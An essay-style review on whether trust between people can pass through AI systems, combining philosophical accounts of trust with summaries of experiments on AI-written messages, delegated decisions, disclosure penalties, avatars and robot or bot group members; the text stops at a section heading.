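Philosophers who doubt that trust can pass through a machine start from what trust is, and many build on Annette Baier's account of it as reliance on another person's good will. In *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), Baier imagines a shop where someone has poisoned food on the shelves. The customers may have no choice but to keep buying there, and they may count on new security guards to frighten off poisoners. Baier writes that "we can still rely where we no longer trust," since the guards can make the food safer even if nobody wishes the customers well.

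One sign of the difference is how people react when things go wrong. Immanuel Kant kept such regular habits that his neighbours used him as a clock. Baier remarks that if he had slept in one day, they might have been disappointed, but he would not have betrayed them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust*, Richard Holton thinks that trusting people means treating them as responsible for what they do and being ready to feel betrayed by them.

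In *From Trust to Trustworthiness*, Karen Jones defines trustworthiness as competence together with direct responsiveness to the fact that someone is counting on you. A river cannot respond to the plans of people who build embankments against it. Share traders anticipate each other's plans, but none of them expects the others to care who is depending on them. A friend who knows that you have arranged your evening around her visit can treat that as a reason to come.

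### Trust in machines and trust through them

Ryan (2020), in *In AI We Trust*, applies these ideas to AI by sorting theories of trust into three groups. Rational accounts treat trust as a prediction that the other will perform, affective accounts require goodwill, and normative accounts require someone who can answer for a failure. An AI system fits only the rational accounts, and Ryan thinks these describe reliance rather than trust because they ignore why the other performs. *Limits of trust in medical AI* (2025) reaches the same conclusion about AI in the clinic, because AI systems have no goodwill towards patients. Ryan also worries that talk of trustworthy AI lets the companies behind it escape blame.

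Ryan was writing about AI built for single tasks, such as detecting fraud. An assistant that reacts to the words "I'm counting on you" by checking its work again is a harder case, at least for Jones's definition. In 1996 Jones allowed for trust in artificial agents, writing that "only agents, natural or artificial, can be trusted" (quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust*). Nejati-Mehr, Friedl and Ward (2026), in *Honesty and Its Limits*, think the answer depends on the kind of system. Anthropic's constitution for its model Claude discusses the model as if it were a person, so it is at least consistent to call Claude honest or dishonest. Yoshua Bengio wants to build a "Scientist AI" without agency, which could be neither honest nor dishonest. Nejati-Mehr, Friedl and Ward take no position on whether any AI system could be a person.

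In *Trustworthy AI* (2024), Kelp and Simion argue that AI systems can already be trustworthy. They define trustworthiness as a disposition to meet one's obligations, and they hold that anything with a function has standards it ought to meet, as a heart ought to pump blood. J. Adam Carter objected that YouTube's recommender could fulfil its function of keeping people watching while spreading conspiracy theories. Kelp and Simion accept that the recommender would then be trustworthy at keeping people watching. Similarly, a mediation app could be trustworthy at getting two quarrelling flatmates to sign an agreement without helping them know each other any better.

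The outcome of this debate does not settle whether trust between people can pass through a machine, because people can trust a friend over the telephone without crediting the telephone with goodwill. The sceptical view therefore needs another premise, which Baier's account of discretion can supply. Baier argues that trusting someone with a thing usually means leaving them some say in how to look after it. Even a child sent to post a letter may have to decide what to do if the mailbox is sealed. A telephone leaves such decisions to the friend, but when a shop owner lets an AI system handle refunds, the system makes them, and a customer with an unusual problem does not benefit from the owner's kindness. An AI system that writes messages falls in between, because the sender may have chosen every point in the message or only pressed a button.

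Some accounts of trust don't require goodwill. We trust strangers for directions without supposing that they are fond of us. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Katherine Hawley holds that trusting someone to do something means believing that they have a commitment to do it and will do it, whatever their motive. On this theory, trust can pass through a machine much more easily. A tenant who sends an AI-written letter promising the rent by Friday owes it by Friday, just as if they had written the letter themselves. The landlord can trust that promise, but has less reason to trust the letter's expressions of regret.

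### Assurance without trust

One argument for the sceptical view does not depend on what machines can feel. In *Trust: The Evolutionary Game of Mind and Society*, the social psychologist Toshio Yamagishi argues that collectivist societies produce security but destroy trust. People in tight networks constantly monitor and control one another, so they feel sure that everyone will follow the rules. They mistake this assurance for trust, although it does not rest on belief in each other's integrity.

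The same could happen to people who deal with each other through a machine. Lending the tool worth 60 makes sense only if the chance that the neighbour will look after it is above two thirds. Suppose half of all neighbours are careful and always return a borrowed ladder on time, while the other half would ruin the tool and return the ladder on time only half the time. The ladder is cheap enough to risk. After a neighbour has returned it on time twice, the chance that this neighbour is careful has risen from 50 to 80 percent, and the owner can lend the tool.

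If an app tracks every loan and charges the borrower's card for anything late or damaged, careless neighbours become as punctual as careful ones. However many loans go well, the owner still has no reason to put the chance that a borrower is careful above 50 percent. If the app shuts down, an owner who understands this stops lending the tool, but one who has mistaken the app's security for trust keeps lending it and loses an average of 15 per loan.

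This argument works against penalties and surveillance, but it is weaker against insurance. If the app only pays the owner for damage and charges the borrower nothing, a careless neighbour has no new reason to be careful, so the owner learns as much from a returned ladder as before. The Internet Encyclopedia makes a similar distinction. Someone who secretly drives behind a friend to check that the friend goes straight home no longer seems to trust them, while parents who buy extra insurance before lending a teenager the car may trust the teenager as much as ever. So a company that wanted neighbours to get to know each other would insure the lender without penalising or monitoring the borrower, though it would have to pay for more broken tools.

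### What an apology is worth

People also judge each other's goodwill by what they write. A thoughtful apology is evidence of sincerity because insincere people seldom take the trouble to write one. The strength of this evidence depends on how much more often sincere people send such apologies than insincere people do.

Suppose someone has broken a borrowed tool, and the owner thinks it equally likely that they are sincerely sorry or not. If 80 percent of sincere people and 20 percent of insincere people write a thoughtful apology, then receiving one raises the chance of sincerity to

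(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 80 percent.

If AI makes apologies so easy that 70 percent of the insincere send one too, the same letter raises it only to

(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.7) ≈ 53 percent.

If sincere people look after the next tool and insincere ones do not, lending again to a borrower who is 80 percent likely to be sincere brings an average gain of 24 − 12 = 12. At 53 percent it brings an average loss of 28 − 16 = 12, so the owner refuses. The sincere borrower is as sorry as before and has written the same letter, but it no longer convinces anyone.

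A letter would remain weak evidence even if AI also helped sincere people who struggle with words. If AI raised the share of sincere people who send a thoughtful apology from 80 to 95 percent, a letter would still bring the chance of sincerity to only about 58 percent. The lack of an apology also becomes less informative. Before AI, someone who sent no thoughtful apology had a 20 percent chance of being sincere. With AI, that chance is 40 percent if the share of sincere people who send one stays at 80 percent. These figures assume that the owner knows how easy apologies have become. An owner who does not know would still take a letter to mean an 80 percent chance of sincerity and would lend to more insincere people.

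The weak point of the argument is the 70 percent figure, since people who are not sorry may not bother to apologise even when it takes ten seconds. If AI doubled the number of apologies from both groups, say from 40 to 80 percent of the sincere and from 10 to 20 percent of the insincere, each letter would be as strong a sign of remorse as before. Letters become a weaker sign only if AI increases apologies proportionally more among the insincere, and experiments are needed to measure how much it does.

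People can also show effort in other ways. Suppose the borrower brings a replacement tool, and 80 percent of sincere people but only 20 percent of insincere ones would do that, whatever they had written. The replacement then raises the chance that the borrower is sincere from 53 to 82 percent. Nejati-Mehr and colleagues describe a businessman, Connor, who notices that a draft contract gives him 17 percent of his partner's profits, although they had agreed on 16. He points out the mistake even though he has no duty to and it costs him money. They argue that honesty beyond what the other person is entitled to expect creates new trust and can bring a business relationship closer to friendship.

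Such acts don't prove that someone is trustworthy, because a patient swindler can be honest for months before taking the money. Machines can also remove the opportunity for them. If the partner's contract software had caught the error first, Connor would have had nothing to point out.

### Banks, courts and referees

One objection to the sceptical view is that people have long trusted each other through third parties. Merchants who never met relied on banks, and parties to a contract rely on courts. Balázs Bodó, who writes about platforms and other technologies that now play a similar role, calls this mediated trust.

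Sceptics can answer that most of this trust goes to the third party. In Ryan's example of an eBay auction, users trust the company and the people who run it to deal with fraud, and rely on its algorithms. A buyer can do both without knowing whether a particular seller is honest. Some philosophers say instead that people trust the whole arrangement. Fei Song, whose view Kelp and Simion discuss, thinks we can trust a network if the people in it have goodwill and its machines are reliable. Caltagirone, Conover and colleagues (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Interpersonal Trust and Technological Reliability*, also treat trust as a property of a network in which people still play a fundamental part. Kelp and Simion object that a network can treat some groups unjustly even when every part of it works as it should. Someone may also trust a hospital as a whole, including its staff and software,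 without trusting the surgeon.

A third party that enforces minimum standards replaces some of the trust between people, but still lets them show that they will do more than the minimum. Nejati-Mehr and colleagues point out that nobody expects professional footballers to own up when the referee wrongly awards them a penalty, because the referees are there to secure the game, whereas friends playing in the park without a referee depend on each other's honesty. Yet Robbie Fowler and Miroslav Klose won a great deal of praise for telling referees that decisions in their favour were wrong, because they could have kept quiet without breaking anybody's trust.

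Trust and assurance also mix. Baier's customers may rely on the shopkeeper's concern for profits while also trusting the shopkeeper not to want them harmed. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Margaret Urban Walker thinks a trustworthy person may act from many motives, including fear of penalties, as long as they do what they should. That would nearly erase Yamagishi's distinction between trust and assurance. Ryan uses an example from Nancy Potter that makes Walker's position hard to accept. A sexist employer treats the women on his staff well because he fears legal sanctions. The women can rely on him while the law is enforced, but it would be odd to say they can trust him.

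A better reply is that trust can start from assurance. Some parents lend a teenager the car while half expecting trouble, in the hope that being trusted will make the teenager more responsible. Philosophers call this therapeutic trust. Insurance makes it possible for parents who could not otherwise take the risk, and a machine that insures strangers or colleagues against each other's mistakes could likewise help them start to trust each other. But trust can grow only if the teenager has some chance to misbehave. If software reported every journey and limited the car's speed, the car would be safer, but the parents would learn little about whether they could trust the teenager.

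### What would count against the view

If a philosopher defines trust as something only beings with goodwill can receive, no experiment will show that people trust a machine. The claim that trust cannot pass between two people through a machine is easier to test, because it implies that the two people learn little about each other's goodwill from what the machine does for them.

To test the argument about assurance, researchers could have pairs of strangers trade for several weeks through a system that penalises cheating, then play one trust game without it. The result would count against the view if senders gave more to the partners who then returned more, and judged this more accurately than senders paired with strangers, because they would have learned whom to trust while using the system. A rise in the amount sent would not be enough on its own, since people may mistake security for trust.

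For messages, experimenters could ask people who had let a partner down to write apologies, some with AI help and some without, and record who later made up for the loss. If readers who knew about the help could still identify those who did, about as accurately as from unaided apologies, the AI-assisted apologies would be conveying sincerity.

Decisions delegated to an AI system need a different test. Bohnet and Zeckhauser's players asked for better odds when a person decided the outcome than when chance did. Experimenters could add a condition in which the other player's AI system decides. If players asked for the same odds there as when a person decided, they would still be treating a bad outcome as something the other player had done to them. Ryan could reply that they were mistaken, like someone who feels betrayed by a broken lift. But unlike the lift, the AI system would have been acting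 for the other player.

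## Do people trust each other less when a machine writes or decides for one of them?

If machines can build trust between people, a person would think better of a partner whose messages an AI system has improved, even after learning about the help. If trust cannot pass through a machine, people would discount words they know a machine wrote and would not treat a machine's decision as their partner's own. If machines take the place of other people, senders would let a machine write and decide for them whenever they could.

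An AI system can affect the other person by changing the words or decision that reaches them, and also through their knowledge or suspicion that it did so. A landlord may like that a tenant's apology is polite but dislike that it sounds like a chatbot. Researchers can separate these effects by hiding the machine's involvement and varying what it writes, or by keeping the text the same and varying what they tell readers about how it was written.

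### Suggested replies

Years before ChatGPT, messaging apps began to offer smart replies, short ready-made answers that a user can send with one tap. In 2017 they made up 12 percent of the messages sent through Gmail. In *Artificial intelligence in communication impacts language and social relationships* (2023), Hohenstein, Kizilcec and colleagues had 219 pairs of online workers discuss a policy question for about seven minutes. They decided at random, separately for each person, whether the app offered suggestions. Participants did not know whether their partner had suggestions or which messages were smart replies.

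A lottery decided who had suggestions, so people whose partners had them differed on average from everyone else only in what their partners sent. Comparing partners who tapped suggestions often with partners who seldom did would have been misleading, because cheerful or hurried people may tap more. Suppose access to suggestions raises the share of suggested messages by 15 percentage points and the partner's rating by 3 points. The estimated gain from sending only suggestions, rather than none, would then be 3/0.15 = 20 points. Economists call this an instrumental-variable estimate, with the lottery as the instrument. It would be misleading if seeing cheerful suggestions made people type more cheerfully, but the tone of the messages that people typed themselves did not change significantly.

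People rated partners who used more suggestions as more cooperative and felt closer to them. For a partner who sent only suggestions, the estimated gains were 16 points for cooperation and 22 for closeness. Suggestions made up 14 percent of messages, so the gains in an ordinary conversation were a small fraction of that. People also wrote more warmly to partners who used suggestions, even when typing their own messages.

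After the conversation, participants guessed how often their partner had used suggestions. The more use they suspected, the less cooperative and more dominant they found the partner, regardless of actual use. The correlation between suspected and actual use was only 0.22, so actual use explained about 5 percent of the variation in suspicion, and someone who had typed every word could still lose goodwill. This evidence is weaker than the evidence on actual use because suspicion was not randomly assigned. Some participants may have suspected a machine because their partner was already being curt.

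Jakesch and colleagues reported a similar pattern in 2019 with Airbnb profiles, some written by people and some by AI. Readers trusted a host less if they suspected that AI had written the profile. *Through the Looking-Glass* (Navajas Fernández, Hancock and Jakesch, 2026) describes how readers of such a mixture start to doubt whether anyone is authentic, which the 2019 paper called the Replicant Effect.

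Suspicion can also help the sender. Hohenstein and colleagues cite an earlier study, Hohenstein and Jung (2020), which found that when conversations went wrong, people trusted the AI more than their partner and gave it some of the blame that the partner would otherwise have received. A tactless message might therefore do less harm to a friendship if the friend blames the app. But if people also credit the machine for kind messages, the sender gets less credit for them.

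In a second experiment, Hohenstein's team gave 291 pairs either Google's suggested messages, a set of positive ones, a set of negative ones or none. Conversations with negative suggestions were more negative in tone than those with positive or Google suggestions. The difference almost disappeared when the researchers excluded the suggested messages from the analysis, so it came mostly from the suggestions people sent, not from changes in how they wrote. The company that picks the suggestions therefore sets part of the tone between its users.

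### When the machine makes the decision

With smart replies a person still chooses what to send, but in *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions* (Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues, 2025), ChatGPT could decide in a person's place. Of the 3,552 people recruited online in Britain, 2,905 played economic games for money and 647 judged whether decisions came from a person or a machine. In every pair of players, one had ChatGPT's support and took the winnings or bore the losses even when ChatGPT decided. In some versions a random draw gave the decision to ChatGPT, and in others the player chose whether to delegate. The partner without support usually gave two answers, one in case the other player decided and one in case ChatGPT did.

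In the trust game, both players started with 5 units, and the sender chose whether to send 2 of them. If the sender did, the receiver got 6 and could return any part. In the prisoner's dilemma, two cooperators earned 5 each and two defectors 3 each, but if only one player defected, the defector earned 8 and the cooperator 1. In the stag hunt, two cooperators earned 8 each, but a lone cooperator earned 1. In the coordination game, players did better if both named the same planet. In the ultimatum game, one player offered the other a share of 10 units, and both got nothing if the other refused.

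| What people did | When the partner decided | When ChatGPT decided for the partner |
|---|---|---|
| Trust game: share who sent money | 74% | 62% |
| Trust game: average return, out of 6 | 2.55 | 2.35 |
| Prisoner's dilemma: share who cooperated | 56% | 49% |
| Stag hunt: share who cooperated | 76% | 70% |
| Coordination game: share who named the most popular planet | 69% | 60% |
| Ultimatum game: average offer, out of 10 | 4.81 | 4.53 |
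| Ultimatum game: smallest acceptable offer | 4.12 | 4.17 |

The amounts that receivers returned are the strongest evidence for the sceptical view. Receivers gave back less when ChatGPT had decided to trust them than when the other person had, even though the returned money went to that person in both cases. The difference is small, a fifth of a unit out of six.

Some of the mistrust was justified. As a receiver, ChatGPT tended to keep the money, so senders who held back were usually right. The mistrust was not justified in the stag hunt. Cooperating there earned 8 units if the partner cooperated and 1 if not, while holding back earned 5 or 4 respectively, so cooperating earned more on average if the partner was more than 50 percent likely to cooperate. ChatGPT always cooperated, so the 30 percent of people who held back each earned 3 units less than they could have. Because ChatGPT was cooperative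 and generous, its involvement raised average payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma, the stag hunt and the ultimatum game, even though people treated it worse.

The questionnaire afterwards pointed to two reasons for the worse treatment. Players expected less of the AI, rating it 2.08 for being trustworthy and cooperative on a scale from 0 to 4, compared with 2.25 for people. They also cared less about a fair split when the AI decided (2.99 against 3.26), although a person would still receive the share. Dvorak's experiment can't show whether people feel betrayed when a partner's AI lets them down, because nobody learned the outcome of any game before making the next decision.

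Players were not significantly less generous to a partner who had chosen to delegate to ChatGPT than to one whose decision had been given to ChatGPT by a random draw. Some players first answered seven questions, such as "fairness or efficiency?", so that ChatGPT could decide as a person with those preferences. Their partners thought this tailoring worked a little, but behaved no differently. An assistant that had read years of someone's messages might represent them better than one given seven answers.

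When delegation was hidden, players could not know whether a person or ChatGPT had decided, and they behaved as they did towards people. Yet they expected others to delegate, rating the likelihood 2.86 on the same scale from 0 to 4. Believing that anyone might be using AI did not make them wary of a particular stranger. They had to be told that the stranger was using it, and the study's judges could rarely tell from the decisions alone. Shown one human and one AI decision, the judges did no better than guessing except in the prisoner's dilemma, where they were right 56 percent of the time. They did better in most games once they could read the reasons that people and ChatGPT gave.

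Players delegated 38 percent of decisions when their partner would know and 41 percent when their partner would not. They most often delegated the decision whether to trust, in 51 percent of cases when their partner would know and 55 percent when their partner would not. Delegating spared them from writing a justification, which may explain part of its appeal, and it also let selfish players avoid blame.

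Dvorak's team collected ChatGPT's decisions from an early 2023 version, so those decisions show how an old model played the games. The players' reactions may be less dated, since they responded to the idea of an AI and never saw its choices.

### Written appeals and altered faces

Letting a machine help with a message seems to reduce trust less than letting it decide. *Experimental Evidence for Efficiency Gains on Trust via AI-Mediated Communication* reports two online studies with 1,637 participants, in which some players could write to the other player before a trust game with real money to try to win their trust. Some wrote with an AI assistant and some without, and the researchers varied whether the help was revealed and whether the writer expected it to be. AI help made little or no difference to trust, even when the other player knew about it. Writers with the assistant finished sooner,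 so they gained more trust per minute of writing.

This is a problem for the signalling argument, which holds that a thoughtful message loses its value as evidence once anyone can produce it. The argument may still hold for messages that are better evidence of goodwill, such as apologies. A stranger's request for money is weak evidence of goodwill whoever wrote it, so AI help takes little evidence away. *The AI penalty and disclosure paradox* (Sahebi, Formosa and Bankins, 2026) cites a 2023 study by Glikson and Asscher in which people found apology emails less authentic, and were less willing to forgive, if the sender had used AI.

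Machines can also change how a speaker looks. Navajas Fernández and colleagues showed 2,000 Americans six short videos each, in which people described someone they knew. Half the descriptions were lies. Some viewers saw the original recordings inside a video-call window. Others saw the speakers with smoothed skin, better lighting and a virtual background, or replaced by an animated avatar. These changes were all made with ordinary features of Microsoft Teams. Viewers said whether they thought the speaker was lying, how sure they were, and how trustworthy the speaker seemed.

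When everyone a viewer saw used an avatar, trust was slightly lower than for original videos, at 0.485 against 0.51 on a scale from 0 to 1. In a separate group that saw original, retouched and avatar videos mixed together, trust was 0.50 for original videos, 0.48 for retouched ones and 0.42 for avatars. One viewer wrote, "I immediately don't trust people who use avatars."

But viewers did not accuse avatars of lying more often. They believed roughly 60 percent of speakers in every condition. They were also no worse at spotting lies, judging between 51 and 54 percent of speakers correctly throughout. The researchers take this to mean that people can believe a speaker without trusting them. Viewers of avatars said they relied less on the speaker's gaze (17 percent, compared with 42 percent for the original videos) and more on how fluently the speaker talked (52 percent, compared with 33 percent).

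The finding on lies offers limited reassurance because people could hardly tell liars from honest speakers to begin with, so there was little skill for an avatar to take away. A $2 bonus for judging at least five of the six videos correctly went to 289 people, and about 219 would have won it by tossing a coin. The viewers also had no way to check the stories and no history with the speakers. A sister who knows how her brother looks when he is making excuses might lose more of her ability to spot his lies if he used an avatar.

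### The penalty for disclosure

People in the video study could see the AI at work, but with text someone has to tell them it was used. Sahebi and colleagues showed 547 people a work email or a social media post in favour of remote work from someone called JT. Readers then learned that JT had written it alone, had used an AI tool to refine it, or had the tool write all of it without oversight. The wording of the email and of the post stayed the same, so any difference in how people judged JT came from what they had been told.

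On a seven-point scale of trustworthiness, JT scored 5.53 for the email written alone, 5.38 for the one refined with AI, and 4.11 for the one written entirely by AI. The difference between the first two scores was not statistically significant. For the social media post, the scores were 5.59, 4.80 and 4.15, so even refining it with AI lowered trust in JT. Readers may expect a post to be heartfelt but an email only to serve a practical purpose.

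The large penalty may not be only a reaction to AI. In the condition where AI wrote everything, JT had sent out a personal opinion without writing or checking it, and readers could also object to that if a secretary had written it. Sahebi and colleagues cite earlier work by some of the same researchers in which people also saw a writer as less of an author of a text, and less responsible for it, when a human had helped.

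When asked about disclosure in general, readers rated it important, at 5.40 out of 7, but said that learning of AI help would not lower their opinion of a text. The paper calls the contrast between this claim and the scores a disclosure paradox. The paradox is narrower than the name suggests, because the question was about AI that helps someone write, and readers of the email more or less forgave that kind of help.

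The amount of AI help also matters when managers write to employees. Digital Watch's *Employees trust managers less when emails use AI* reports that 83 percent of employees considered a manager sincere if AI had contributed a little to an email, compared with 40 percent if it had contributed a lot. They minded AI use less when the email only conveyed facts, and they judged their supervisors more harshly than themselves for the same amount of help. PsyPost's *Managers who use AI to write emails seen as less sincere* adds that employees generally found AI-assisted emails polished and professional, but saw managers who relied heavily on AI as less caring and less competent.

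Samuel Meyers of the Hebrew University of Jerusalem and his colleagues found the largest trust penalty, in six studies published in *The Leadership Quarterly* in 2026. *Six studies reveal the trust penalty of using AI on the job* (Dolan, 2026) describes the game they used. Workers wrote a social media post by any method they liked, then reported how many minutes they had spent on it. Detection software classified each post as the worker's own writing, AI text or plagiarism. A manager saw only the software's result, not the post, and then either relied on the reported time or paid to check it.

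Relying on an honest worker earned the manager $1.50, checking earned $1.00, and relying on a worker who had exaggerated earned nothing. Compared with checking, relying could gain $0.50 or lose $1.00, so Coleman's threshold is 1.00/(0.50 + 1.00), or two thirds, the same as for lending the neighbour a tool. Among 392 managers, the chance of relying on the worker was 68 percent if the worker had written the post, 24 percent if AI had written it, and 11 percent if the worker had copied it from someone else.

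These figures come from managers judging one particular claim, how long a worker said a post took. Someone who had a post generated in a minute has more reason to exaggerate the time than someone who spent twenty minutes writing it. A manager could doubt the reported minutes and still trust the same worker with a client. However, the drop also appeared on standard trust questionnaires, and it remained after the researchers controlled for how competent and professional the managers thought the worker was. The managers learned about the AI from software, whereas a worker who volunteered the information might have got some credit for candour.

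A field study in which academic supervisors assessed real work by graduate students pointed the same way, according to Avi Belizovsky (2026) on the Israeli science site Hayadan. Belizovsky reports that the penalty occurred even where an organisation permitted AI, and that only active encouragement weakened it until it was no longer statistically significant. Dolan gives the same account. Tangermann (2026), in *Remember When Bosses Were Forcing Their Workers to Use AI?*, writes instead that employees lose trust even at workplaces that encourage AI. Both accounts are compatible with a smaller penalty that the study could not distinguish from zero.

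### Why people hide it

Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann of the University of Arizona found that disclosing AI use lowered trust in a range of people, including analysts, professors and artists. They think disclosure makes the work look less legitimate because readers still expect human effort. Schilke (2026) finds this ironic, since people often disclose their AI use to be transparent. They still recommend disclosure in the University of Arizona's *Being honest about using AI at work makes people trust you less*, because trust fell furthest when others discovered AI use that someone had not disclosed.

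Whether employees are better off disclosing AI use then depends on the chance of getting caught. Meyers's figures allow a rough estimate. If an employee discloses, there is a 24 percent chance that the manager relies on them. Suppose that hiding it gives a 68 percent chance if nobody finds out and an 11 percent chance, the figure for plagiarists, if somebody does. If q is the chance of discovery, hiding gives 68 − 57q percent, which is better than disclosing as long as q is below 44/57, or about 77 percent. Few employees who have touched up a report with a chatbot are that likely to be caught.

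If a company's encouragement raised the figure for disclosed use to 60, employees would benefit from hiding their AI use only if the chance of discovery was below 8/57, or 14 percent. This suggests that an employer who wants to know about AI use will learn more by welcoming it than by buying detection software, which would have to catch more than three quarters of users to have the same effect.

USC Marshall's *Why Are Employees Reluctant To Disclose AI Use to Their Bosses?* reports research by Eric Anicich and Jeslyn Brouwers, who found that mistrust of the organisation also discourages workers from being open about AI. This could be circular, as wary employees hide their use and managers who discover it become warier. Meyers and his colleagues fear that "shadow AI", the undisclosed use of such tools at work, will grow.

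Hiding AI use also harms people who don't use AI. Each time readers discover a hidden case, they have more reason to suspect the next message, and Hohenstein's participants were bad at working out whom to suspect. People who hide their AI use get all the benefit and suffer only a small part of the harm, so they have little reason to stop.

### Does the penalty fade as AI becomes normal?

So far, the evidence suggests that people who use AI themselves still mind when others use it. Nearly half of Dvorak's players had used ChatGPT, and they did not treat the AI's owner significantly better than players who had not. Sahebi's results stayed the same after adjusting for readers' experience with AI, as did the results on avatars. In Meyers's studies, even managers who used AI tools trusted employees less for using them.

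All of these compare people with more and less experience at one moment, but a norm is shared by a whole group. A manager may use a chatbot every day and still suspect that using one looks lazy. Two findings come closer to testing norms. The first is the effect of a policy that encourages AI, since everyone in the company learns from it what counts as acceptable. The second comes from the video study, where avatars reduced trust about three times as much among viewers who also saw ordinary faces as in the other group. If that holds outside the laboratory, the penalty will be worst while some people use AI and others do not, and will shrink once nearly everyone does. But viewers who see several kinds of video may be rating each one against the others, which would exaggerate the penalty in the mixed group.

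Norms may not move in one direction. Tangermann describes the head of a recruiting company who received so many AI-written messages from employees that she banned them for internal communication. But Sahebi and colleagues cite Nkembuh's 2025 study of remote professional collaboration, in which AI-mediated communication lowered trust at first, though openness about the AI later strengthened working relationships. Most of the experiments described here involve strangers interacting for a few minutes, which is too short to learn that a colleague who uses AI still keeps promises. Researchers could find out whether the trust penalty is fading by repeating Sahebi's experiment with the same email every two years.

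The evidence so far best supports the sceptical view when a machine makes the decision. People sent less money to a partner whose AI would respond, and returned less to a partner whose AI had decided to trust them. Support is weaker when a machine helps with writing, since players in a trust game accepted openly AI-assisted messages and readers forgave JT for polishing an email with AI. The displacement view is right that many people will let a machine decide for them if they can, even when the other person will know. However, Dvorak's players were strangers, so they had no relationship to neglect.

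Suggested replies are still the best case for the view that machines can help people trust each other, but the warmth they produced depended on partners not knowing that a machine had suggested the words. Hohenstein and colleagues also recorded how cooperative people seemed, without testing whether they would keep a promise. An advocate of this view would need to show that people who know about the help still come to trust each other more, and that the partners they trust deserve it.

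## Can a machine in the group improve how people treat each other?

Smart replies and delegated decisions serve one side of a relationship, but other machines serve a whole group without taking sides, much like Coleman's intermediaries. Such a machine may play a game with three strangers, run a group chat or mediate a dispute over a refund. If machines can build trust between people, group members should open up to each other and help each other more, even after the machine is gone. If trust cannot pass through a machine, groups may agree more often or finish a task sooner, but their members will know no more about each other's goodwill. If machines take the place of other people, members will rely on the machine to draw out quiet members and calm angry ones, and may forget how to do so themselves.

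Most experiments on groups that include a machine recorded outcomes that are easier to measure than trust, such as minutes of talk, agreement or correct answers. More talk doesn't necessarily mean more trust, because a joke can get strangers talking too.

### Robots at the table

Jung, Martelaro and Hinds (2015), in *Using Robots to Moderate Team Conflict*, tested a robot that responds to insults. Each of their 57 teams had two participants, a robot and an actor who made either a work-related or a personal attack while the team was solving a problem. The robot either tried to repair the damage or did not intervene. To the researchers' surprise, teams were more aware of the conflict after a personal attack if the robot had intervened. Groups tend to hush up such attacks, and the robot's remark apparently made it harder to pretend that nobody had broken a rule.

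The researchers took this as a sign that robots can help teams handle conflict. That may be right, since a team is unlikely to resolve a conflict it ignores. But they measured mood, performance and how people saw the conflict and each other's contributions, not trust between teammates.

A robot that admitted mistakes had a clearer effect on conversation. In *Vulnerable robots positively shape human conversational dynamics in a human–robot team*, Traeger, Sebo and colleagues (2020) had 51 groups of three people build railway routes on tablets with a small humanoid robot. A round succeeded only if all four players finished their sections, and the researchers rigged the game so that each player, including the robot, failed twice in 30 rounds. In some groups the robot ended each round by showing vulnerability, for example by apologising for a mistake, telling a story about its soccer team or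 making a corny joke. In others it recited facts, such as the share of rounds won, or said nothing.

With the vulnerable robot, each person spoke for 254 seconds on average, compared with 124 seconds with the factual robot and 120 with the silent one. Most of this talk was between people, who talked to each other for a total of 178 minutes across all groups with the vulnerable robot and 83 minutes with each of the other two. People talked about as much with the factual robot as with the silent one, which suggests that the factual robot had not simply dampened the conversation. People with the vulnerable robot also described their groups as more positive and more fun, but not as more supportive, which is the closest of these descriptions to trust. Because the vulnerable robot mixed apologies with jokes and invented memories, the experiment can't show that admitting mistakes made the difference.

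An earlier experiment with the same game looked at what people did just after someone had failed. *The Ripple Effects of Vulnerability* (Sebo, Traeger and colleagues, 2018) compared 18 teams that had a vulnerable robot with 17 that had a factual one. People explained their own mistakes 71 percent of the time with the vulnerable robot and 51 percent with the factual one. With the vulnerable robot, they also consoled teammates more often (20 percent against 13) and laughed together more often (31 percent against 19).

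Explaining a mistake to strangers takes some trust, so these results bear more directly on the question than minutes of talk do. But they are fragile, because the researchers compared 16 behaviours and the three differences had p-values of about 0.04, just under the usual limit of 0.05. A strict correction for 16 comparisons would lower that limit to about 0.003. People admitted failure (87 percent) and apologised (14 percent) equally often in both conditions, so the robot's example did not lead more people to own up. The two conditions also had almost the same scores, 5.62 and 5.53 out of 7, on a questionnaire about psychological safety, the belief that one can take risks in a team without being shamed for it.

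In more recent work, researchers have asked people how close they feel to each other. Dolan (2025), in *New study shows that a robot's feedback can shape human relationships*, reports that a robot's feedback during a shared task changed how close the human participants felt, and that the effect varied with the robot's appearance and way of communicating. If so, a result from one robot does not reliably predict the effect of another.

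### Bots that make random moves

Software can change a group without talking to its members. Shirado and Christakis (2017), in *Locally noisy autonomous agents improve global human coordination in network experiments*, recruited 4,000 people online and placed them in 230 networks of 20 positions. Each player chose one of three colours and could see only the colours of direct neighbours. The goal was for no two neighbours to have the same colour, and everyone's pay depended on how quickly the network reached it.

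The game is hard because players can get stuck even when each one chooses sensibly. Two neighbours may both be green, and each may find that switching to orange or purple would cause at least as many clashes with other neighbours. Neither has a reason to switch, so the network stays stuck until someone makes a move that looks wrong.

In most sessions, bots replaced three of the players. The bots normally picked the colour that caused the fewest clashes, but some versions chose at random 10 or 30 percent of the time. Of nine combinations of randomness and position, only bots with 10 percent randomness in the best-connected positions beat the all-human groups. Networks with these bots solved 17 of 20 games within five minutes, compared with 20 of 30 for people alone, and the median time fell from 232 seconds to 103. The bots' random moves broke up dead ends and also changed how people played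 with each other in parts of the network that had no bot. Bots without randomness prolonged the dead ends, while those with 30 percent unsettled everybody. The successful combination worked about as well in a further experiment in which 340 players knew about the bots.

The noisier the bots were, the less satisfied players were with their neighbours, so a group can work better together while its members are less happy with each other. The experiment did not measure trust, and the game required little of it, because everyone earned money from the same result and nobody could gain by letting a neighbour down.

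*Network Engineering Using Autonomous Agents Increases Cooperation in Human Groups* (Shirado and Christakis, 2020) reports a later experiment with 1,024 people in 64 networks. They played a public-goods game, in which players can pay to benefit others or exploit them by keeping their own money while benefiting from what others pay. Cooperation in such games usually declines, but when bots intervened in people's choice of partners, it rose from 60.4 percent at the start to 79.4 percent at the end.

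This is closer to trust, because generous players take a risk. But the rise has two possible explanations. The bots may have brought together people who had learned to expect good things of each other, or free riders may have started to pay because they would otherwise lose their partners. The second would be assurance. To tell them apart, the researchers would have to fix everyone's partners, remove the bots and let people keep playing.

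### How the Habermas Machine finds a statement

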